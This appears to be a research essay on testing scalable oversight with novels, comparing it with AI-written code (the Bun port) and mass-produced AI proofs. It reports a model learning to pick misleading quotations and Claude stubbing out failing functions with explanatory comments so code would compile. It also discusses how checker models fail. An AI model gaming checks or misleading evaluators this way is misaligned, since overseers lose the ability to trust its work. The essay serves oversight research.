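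Cutting up the book therefore gave labelers pieces they had time to judge and let a model summarize a text some 60 times longer than its context window. The second result concerns the model's capabilities and would have interested a developer who didn't care about oversight. Someone who defended the project in an online discussion as a first experiment in supervising a task piece by piece conceded this, and thought that research on oversight should use the longest text the model can handle.

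GPT-3's context window was too small to hold a text that would take a person far too long to read. OpenAI's labelers read about 600 tokens in 2.5 minutes, so they could have read everything that fit in the window in less than nine minutes. A person can supervise such a model directly, so researchers could not use it to practise supervising a model that has read more than they have time to read. More generally, it is hard to practise supervising superhuman systems while the available systems are worse than people at most things.

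Context windows have since grown almost 500-fold. In 2023, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, still had to cut up the books they wanted GPT-4 to summarize. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a window of one million tokens for all four of the company's current Claude models, and Google Cloud's *Long context* describes the same size as standard for Gemini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000. (OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to the release tracker endoflife.date.)

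| Model | Context window (tokens) | Novels of average length that fit | Time for a labeler to read that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in the 2021 experiment | 2,048 | less than 2% of one | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4, 2023 | about 8,000 | 6% of one | 33 minutes |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 128,000 | one | 9 hours |
| Current Claude models, 2026 | 1,000,000 | seven | 69 hours |

The average book length used here is 127,000 tokens, which comes from the books that Karpinska and colleagues collected. Developers differ somewhat in how they count tokens, so the figures are approximate.

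When a model has a whole novel in its context window and the evaluator hasn't read the book, the situation is much closer to the one that worries researchers. When GPT-3 got the plot wrong in a final summary, the missing fact had often been lost several steps earlier, and training could not have taught the model to hide a scene it never received. A model with the full text can choose genuine but misleading quotations, as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to do with much shorter passages. The evaluator doesn't know what else is in the book and so has no other passages to compare them with.

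The larger window also removes the practical reason for cutting up the book. Wu and colleagues considered training one model to go straight from book to summary, but this would have required a very large window. Developers can now do it. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, giving a model the entire text could work much better than searching for relevant passages. If an oversight method that works through fixed pieces produces worse summaries than a model that reads the whole book, developers will be tempted to train on whole-book summaries instead. Nobody has time to judge those summaries against the book, so developers would have to score them by some easier measure, which the 2021 experiment was trying to avoid.

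More flexible ways of dividing the work might keep up. Suppose the summary of chapter 1 omits a character who appears in chapter 2. The model working on chapter 2 could query a model that has read chapter 1 to find out who she is. Wu and colleagues' preferred design, in which labelers judge a summary against the book itself with a model's help, has also become more practical, because the model can now have the whole book available when it answers a labeler's question.

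### How well models read a novel

A model may still fail to understand a text that fits in its context window. Google Cloud claims that Gemini retrieves information from long inputs with more than 99% accuracy. In a common test of retrieval, called "needle in a haystack", the model has to find an unrelated sentence inserted into a long document. The sentence stands out from its surroundings, and the model doesn't have to connect it with anything else.

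Karpinska and colleagues designed their test, NoCha (short for "A Novel Challenge"), to be harder. They recruited 23 readers, who wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books they had already read, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. For example, the two claims might be that the heroine sells the house to her sister and that she sells it to her son. The model receives the entire book with one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one.

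Scoring by pairs makes it harder to succeed by luck. A model that calls every claim true gets about half of the claims right but none of the pairs, while a model that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs. Some models did worse than chance, probably because they often gave both claims in a pair the same answer.

The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of its pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. No open-weight model, the kind anyone can download, beat random guessing. Karpinska and colleagues put human accuracy at 97.4%, the rate at which new readers agreed with the original labels. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the human figure counts single claims and theirs count pairs. If the 152 claims those readers checked formed 76 pairs and the four disagreements all fell in different pairs, the readers would have scored about 95%. If GPT-4o's errors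 were independent, its score would correspond to judging about 75% of single claims correctly, so it was far behind people by either measure.

Retrieval scores did little to predict this. GPT-4 Turbo found the inserted sentence every time in the simplest version of the haystack test, but got only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book. So the models were least reliable on whole-book claims, which are also the hardest for an evaluator to check from a page reference.

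Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that a search program ranked most relevant to each claim. On a set of pairs that all the commercial models had judged, GPT-4o scored 29% with five excerpts, 51% with 50 excerpts, and 58% with the whole book. The 50 excerpts made up at most 39% of a book, and adding the rest raised the score by only about seven points.

Models did substantially worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds. In 2021, OpenAI's labelers had complained of a similar weakness in GPT-3's summaries of science fiction and fantasy. GPT-3 had worked from small pieces of text, while the newer models had the full book, so a larger context window evidently did not solve the problem by itself.

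These scores are from 2024, and developers have replaced the models several times since. *SagaScale*, from January 2026, tested 12 models on novels that average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, at least twice the average in NoCha. Most models still struggled, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Google has since released stronger models, so the best current models probably read long novels better than the NoCha scores suggest. However, a program wrote *SagaScale*'s questions using outside sources such as Wikipedia pages. Such questions are likely to favor events that a plot summary would mention, and a novel with its own Wikipedia page may already be familiar to a model.

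*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests something closer to the evaluator's job. Models had to detect false statements in summaries of novels, using texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and did not do it reliably. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result matters mainly to someone who wants to run a cheap checker on their own computers. It is weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

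A stand-in task needs a model that has most of the relevant knowledge but still makes mistakes, and GPT-4o's performance on NoCha fits. If a model almost never misreads a novel, an evaluator has few natural errors to find. Researchers would then have to plant errors, assign the model a false answer to defend, or train it to win approval.

### A second model as a cheap reader

An evaluator who has no time to read a novel can ask a model that has read it. At Anthropic's listed price of $4 per million input tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 can read an average novel for about 51 cents. Checking 24 claims separately, resending the whole book each time, would cost about $12 plus the charge for the answers. Kim and colleagues paid people $200 to check five summaries of one book, or $40 per summary. The work took about 11 hours, even though the checkers had already read the book.

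If the second model is reliable, the gap nearly disappears. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how reliably models could check 723 claims about seven books, 69 of which human readers had marked as unfaithful. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, scored only 58.2 out of 100 on F1 for unfaithful claims. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that a checker catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If both shares were 58%, the checker would catch 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims, miss 29, and wrongly flag 29 faithful ones.

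Models given only the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence did worse than models given the whole book or passages found by a search program. The quotations were often short and hard to interpret out of context. They may be enough for someone who remembers the story but not for a checker that has never seen the rest of it.

Models had already proved much better at checks that do not require the book. Chang and colleagues had four experienced proofreaders mark anything confusing in GPT-4's summaries of 100 books, working from the summaries alone. One summary seemed to describe a man marrying his brother to their mother. GPT-4 then did the same job, using definitions and examples of each type of problem. Human reviewers considered 78.2% of GPT-4's marks justified, compared with 79.7% of the proofreaders' marks. The researchers estimated that using the model saved $15,000 and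 500 hours of human work. But both were judging coherence, and a summary can be coherent even if it names the wrong murderer throughout.

Current models are probably better at checking facts than Claude 3 Opus was. Suppose a checker judges 95% of both true and false claims correctly, and a summary contains 22 true claims and two false ones. On average, the checker flags 1.9 of the false claims and 1.1 of the true ones. The evaluator then looks up about three claims instead of 24, and there is a 90% chance that both errors are among them. A random spot check of three claims would include both errors about 1% of the time.

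This calculation assumes that the two models make independent errors. Two copies of the same model, or two models that learned from similar data, may well misread the same scene. A checker that shared both of the first model's misreadings would miss both false claims. Its overall accuracy would barely reflect this, since even a checker that accepted everything would be right about 22 of the 24 claims, or 92%. Developers should measure how often a checker catches the errors that a particular model makes. If they also use the checker's verdicts as rewards in training, they will have to repeat the measurement, because training may favor errors the checker misses.

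Human readers can supply these measurements for novels, but not for work that nobody can judge. For that work, the evaluator has to decide whether to trust the second model, which is difficult for the same reasons it was difficult to trust the first. A weaker model with a good record may deserve more trust than a stronger one, but it may also miss more.

A second model can still belong in an oversight experiment, since most proposed methods rely on AI help. Researchers should treat it as part of the method they are testing and keep human readers as the source of ground truth. If they use its verdicts as the answer key, the experiment can show only that evaluators agree with a system the researchers have already chosen to trust.

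### Books the model already knows

A model may be able to answer questions about a famous book without the text. Wu and colleagues found this when they asked GPT-3 the questions in NarrativeQA, which come from Wikipedia plot summaries, without giving it any summaries of the books. The largest version achieved state-of-the-art results on all but one measure, where it came very close. On most measures, it did far better than the question-answering model that worked from the team's summaries.

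They also had their model summarize a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters' names changed. Voldemort, whom other characters call "you-know-who", had a new name, but the model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort, a name it could have known only from its earlier training. A labeler noticed something similar with *Star Wars*, when a summary used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter although the passage did not mention it.

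In these two cases, the model remembered the original story correctly. In others, its memory introduced errors, such as replacing a fictional actor with a real one. An evaluator who checked the *Harry Potter* summary against the altered text would mark Voldemort's name as a mistake, but one who relied on general knowledge would accept it.

Changing the names in a well-known novel is also a poor way to keep a model from recognizing it. Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from another test that had replaced important names in such novels, and the model identified both the original novels and the changes. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete several of BookSum's reference summaries from only their opening words.

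Knowledge from training is not always a flaw in an oversight experiment. In Cotra's medical example, the model's knowledge comes from training, and the layperson still cannot tell which answers to believe. A model that has memorized a famous novel also knows more than a person who has never read it. But that person may have seen the film, and can quickly find the plot online unless the rules forbid it. The researchers also can't tell whether the model got an answer from the text or from memory. If it came from memory, a good score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a document it has never seen.

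### How long a new book stays new

The usual remedy is to test models on books that came out after their training data ends. OpenAI used books from 2020, and Kim and colleagues used books from 2023 and 2024. Chang and colleagues chose books from the previous year and admitted that some might still have been in some models' training data. But they found no plot summaries of these books online, only reviews that avoided spoilers, so the models could not have memorized a summary.

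A recently published book can still overlap with what a model learned in training. One of OpenAI's 40 test books was *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a new prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. GPT-3 had already learned about the trilogy, and a labeler noticed that one summary mentioned characters who do not appear in the prequel. A novel that shares no characters or setting with earlier books is a safer choice.

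Using recently published books also protects a test only until models are trained on later data. Anthropic gives August 2023 as the end of Claude 3 Opus's training data, so some of the 2023 books used by Kim and colleagues may have been published before that cutoff. The company's later models have cutoffs in 2025 or 2026, after every novel in NoCha was published. Researchers can no longer use a novel's publication date to rule out that it was in the training data, though the date doesn't prove that it was.

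A novel can stay new to the latest model for only a short time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a model released on June 9, 2026, with training data up to January. *Claude Fable 5.1* describes its successor, released on September 1 with data up to June. A novel from February 2026 was certain to be new to the latest Fable model for only 12 weeks. Cutoffs also differ between companies. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on April 30, 2026, so a novel from May would be new to Astra but perhaps not to Fable 5.1.

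Researchers can check for memorized answers by asking the same questions without the book. When Kim and colleagues ran this test, their checkers did extremely poorly, which suggests that the checkers did not already know the stories. If a model does well without the book, it has probably learned about the book elsewhere, or the questions may be easy to guess. Either way, researchers can drop those questions before they test an oversight method.

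They can also keep replacing the books. Karpinska and colleagues committed to adding new novels to NoCha and withheld most of the claims so that developers could not train on them. Chang and colleagues recommended that researchers collect new books of their own. Collecting new data need not cost much if the readers have already read the books for pleasure. NoCha's readers wrote about six to ten pairs an hour and received $3 to $5 per pair. The whole collection cost $3,330. Paying people to read 67 novels at 12 hours each would have added about 800 hours of work.

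New books make it harder to measure progress, because this year's novels may be easier than last year's. Researchers can estimate the difference by testing an older model on both sets, as long as its training data ends before either set was published. They have to do this while the model is still available, and Anthropic commits to keeping Fable 5.1 available only until September 1, 2027.

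## What a novel leaves out of the real problem

In 2026, people had to decide whether to rely on AI-written work that nobody had time to read or that very few people could understand. This work included a program of about a million lines, the everyday code changes at a software company, and several hundred mathematical proofs. A novel reproduces the shortage of time well, but it is a poorer stand-in for the other things that made this work hard to check.

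### A million lines of code and one engineer

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and that the job took 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the finished change added 1,009,272. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he is not a neutral source.

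Reading the whole change at five seconds per line would take about 1,400 hours, as long as reading almost 120 novels, and Sumner did not try to. At least two more copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he compared a lot of the code with the original himself. When something kept going wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

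Reviewing the code was difficult partly because it required expertise. In one case, the new code called another library to close a connection, then immediately released memory that the library was still using. The code compiled and looked plausible. To see the fault, a reviewer had to know that this library closes connections a moment after the call. But Sumner thinks anyone who understands the Zig version can understand the Rust version, so his team already had most of the expertise it needed and mainly lacked the time to read the code.

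Bun's tests also gave the port an excellent independent check. They are written in TypeScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself uses, and they make more than a million comparisons between expected and actual results. Claude's port had to pass them all, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped. The tests could serve as a check because the new program was meant to do what the old one did, whereas most new software has no predecessor to match.

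Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then failed. One came from a line that looks the same in both languages, so a reviewer comparing the two texts line by line would have seen a match. Zig runs that line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive.

### Code review when AI writes most of the changes

Few teams have a million tests written in advance, and most rely on colleagues to read one another's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The company reached the target after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to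 AI, based on its own labels.

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't show how much the absolute numbers changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with reviewer comments rose from 39 to about 65. People were doing more detailed review in total, but the amount of code that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold.

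No single change was long. The median was 61 lines, which takes about five minutes to read at the same five seconds per line, and the reviewers were engineers who worked on the same software. Their task was more like checking a thousand short stories than one long novel. This is very close to Shlegeris's central case, in which people could judge any one item but lack the resources to judge them all.

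The independent check was much weaker than Bun's. He and colleagues found that developers reversed changes, or had to fix them afterward, no more often than before. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's target, merged pull requests per engineer, could not serve as a check because it counts a change the same whether or not anybody read it.

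### Hundreds of proofs at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14.

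Length was probably not the main obstacle. Scientific American reported that experts had earlier examined an OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages that contained ten results. At 25 pages per result, 372 results would fill about 9,300 pages, or 27 novels of 350 pages each. One person reading full-time could finish that many novels in two months.

Very few people can follow the mathematics, however, and each of them can follow only some of it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favorite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores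 y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Mathematicians have a kind of check that readers of novels lack. If someone translates a proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can verify every step, even if the person running the check understands none of the mathematics. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that the check does not establish whether a result is new or important.

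Experts found that two of the most exciting results in the earlier 250-page paper used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. A logical check could not have detected this, because a missing citation, like an omission from a summary, is visible only to someone who knows what should be there.

The computer also checks only the Lean version, which may differ from the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Even if Hansen and OpenAI are both right, the computer has not checked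 the written proof that people were trying to read.

### Concepts that reading does not supply

One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds. Someone without years of training in geometry could read every page and still not know what it claims. A popular novel doesn't require specialist training. Even science fiction with an elaborate invented world normally gives readers the explanations they need to follow the plot.

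OpenAI's next announcement shows how much can depend on a single concept. In late October, OpenAI reported a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying particle physics, "exists", which roughly means that it has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. A committee of five physicists kept the proof private while they examined it, then released the Lean code.

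A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept without proof of further properties. In a follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same critic complains that the committee's assessments mostly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If the critic is right, the announcement would be misleading even if every step in the proof were correct. A layperson could run the Lean check successfully without realizing that the meaning of "exists" was in question.

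Researchers could include such concepts in a reading task by replacing the novel with a graduate textbook and having specialists establish the answers. But they would then lose much of the advantage of using novels, because hiring any fluent reader for 12 hours would no longer be enough.

### A reason to conceal mistakes

A model can misrepresent a novel in its summary, but an evaluator can always compare a quotation with the book, which the model did not write and cannot change. An AI system that writes software may also write the comments that explain it and the tests meant to catch its errors. The code, comments and tests may then agree only because they share a mistake.

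The Bun port came close to this problem. When Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it began replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones and writing long comments to explain its workarounds. Claude need not have meant to deceive anyone, because Sumner had asked for code that compiled, and empty functions do compile. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions anyway, but only because Claude had not written the tests.

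Researchers can give a model a reason to mislead people about a novel by rewarding it for approval or, as in the debate experiments, by assigning it a false answer to defend. These setups test how well evaluators resist one misleading argument at a time on a question the researchers chose, but not whether evaluators would notice a system that misleads them rarely, on questions it chooses, over months of otherwise good work.

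People who publish a model's work may also have reasons to show only the best of it. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released figures on how many it had attempted, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. A model that attempts many problems has many chances to produce a convincing wrong proof. If it correctly solved 340 of 4,000 problems, and 1% of the other 3,660 attempts produced a wrong proof that looked right, the published collection would contain about 37 wrong proofs, or one in ten. If the model had needed only 400 attempts to solve the same 340 problems, the same 1% would add less than one wrong proof. In an experiment with novels, researchers see every summary the model writes, including the bad ones.

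### Consequences outside the text

The accuracy of a novel's summary depends only on the novel, but whether a program works also depends on what people do with it. In Bun's code for storing file names, Claude had put a temporary value of 64 where the original used a much larger number, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. A comment marked the value as temporary, but a reader couldn't tell from the code how many file names a real project has. Some projects had more than the new limit, and Bun crashed on them.

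Errors can also spread to other work. The sign error in one of OpenAI's manuscripts also invalidated two others. An error in an early summary of a book can spread to the final summary, but it stays within an experiment that nobody relies on. Sumner's port, in contrast, has been part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, since June 17. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that had not yet been generally released in his own copy of Claude Code.

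An evaluator can sometimes judge work by its consequences. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to the new Bun, which is some evidence that the port works. He also set up a fuzzer, a program that constantly feeds software generated inputs to see whether it fails. It had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. No amount of use would reveal a mistake in a summary of a novel, since nothing happens when the summary is wrong.

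Novels are harder to check than software in one respect, because the evaluator has to decide before seeing any results. This makes novels a reasonable imitation of cases such as deciding whether to let an AI system do something that nobody can undo. But an experiment with novels cannot show whether evaluators know when to wait for results, or whether they would decide differently if a mistake could harm someone.

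### Parts that do not come in order

OpenAI's 2021 procedure relied on a book's pages being in order. In an online discussion of the experiment, one commenter thought that supervising an AI system's plans would be more like summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages shuffled.

Software can be worse than this, because there may be no correct order to restore. The Zig version of Bun consisted of 1,448 files that compiled as one unit. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 packages, but some parts depended on each other in a circle, with A needing B, B needing C, and C needing A. Whichever part a reviewer reads first refers to something they haven't read. Sumner had Claude work out where the circular code should go and then move it. About 16,000 compiler errors appeared only after the move.

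The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of parts. A text with n parts has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of parts that might affect each other. An average novel cut into 217 passages has 23,436 such pairs, but 216 of them are simply one passage followed by the next, and a reader who starts at page 1 meets most of the important connections along the way. The files of the old Bun form 1,047,628 pairs. Most of these have nothing to do with each other, but a reviewer has to find out which ones do before dividing up the work.

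This is the easiest of the missing features to add to a book task. Researchers could shuffle the passages before evaluators see them, then test whether an assistant helps the evaluators judge claims about the story. The researchers would still know the right answers, because other people could read the book in its normal order. A shuffled novel would test whether a method can find the connections between parts, although it would not contain circular dependencies like Bun's.

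### Other stand-in tasks

Researchers have other ways to imitate work that evaluators cannot judge. Some supply what the novel lacks, but they usually lose something else.

| Stand-in task | Gap | Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about a whole novel | Time, or information if evaluators cannot open the book | People who have read it | Evaluators could understand every page |
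| Expert science questions given to non-experts (GPQA) | Ability, mixed with missing facts | An answer key written by experts | The best models now make few errors |
| Code with planted bugs | Time, and ability for subtle bugs | A record of what the researchers changed | Planted bugs may not resemble natural ones |
| Weaker models supervising stronger ones | Ability, but between models | Existing answer keys | Weak models may not make the mistakes people make |
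| Research problems with unpublished solutions | Ability | The experts who solved them | There are few problems, and experts must read every attempt |

GPQA's science questions, which people cannot easily answer with a web search, come much closer than a novel does to creating an ability gap. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, which it has since replaced, correctly answered 93.2% of the questions in the Diamond subset without tools, leaving only about seven natural errors to study per 100 questions. Some of those may be faults in the answer key. Researchers can instead look for tasks that current models still often fail, as Elasky and colleagues did with visual puzzles.

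Researchers can plant as many bugs as they want to study, and they know exactly where each one is. But if a reviewer finds a genuine bug that was already there, it counts as a false alarm because it isn't in the answer key. And a person who inserts a bug may choose a kind that people tend to think of, whereas the regressions in Bun included a line that looked the same in both languages.

Researchers could instead use Bun's 19 regressions, giving evaluators the code as it was before each fix and seeing who finds the fault. These are natural errors made by a capable model, they got past AI reviewers and a very large test suite, and the later fix shows where each one was. But there are only 19, and because somebody noticed them, they may be easier to find than those that remain. The fixes are also public, so researchers would have to use a model that had not trained on them.

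In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied supervision without human judges. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, then compared it with the same strong model trained on correct answers. They expressed the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" means the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, "supervisor" means the weak model's own score, and "ceiling" means the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If these scores are 75%, 60% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A strong model that only copied the weak model's mistakes would recover none.

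The strong models often did better than their supervisors, which is encouraging if we hope to train systems more capable than ourselves. The experiments are easy to repeat, and the strong models have abilities their supervisors lack. But a strong model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it may predict and copy human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this difference. The method also can't show whether an assistant helps a person, since no person takes part.

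The closest imitation of the October manuscripts may be First Proof, a challenge from early 2026 with ten research-level problems. The experts who set the problems had already solved them, and at least a couple had been open for years. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review. First Proof tests whether AI systems can write proofs, but researchers could also use problems like these to test oversight. Mathematicians from other fields would judge each attempt with an assistant's help, and the experts would then grade their verdicts. The experts could not simply compare an attempt with the known solution, because a correct proof might take a different route. Someone who has read a novel once can rate many summaries of it, but an expert has to work through each new proof, so ten problems and a few competing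 methods could take a great deal of a specialist's time.
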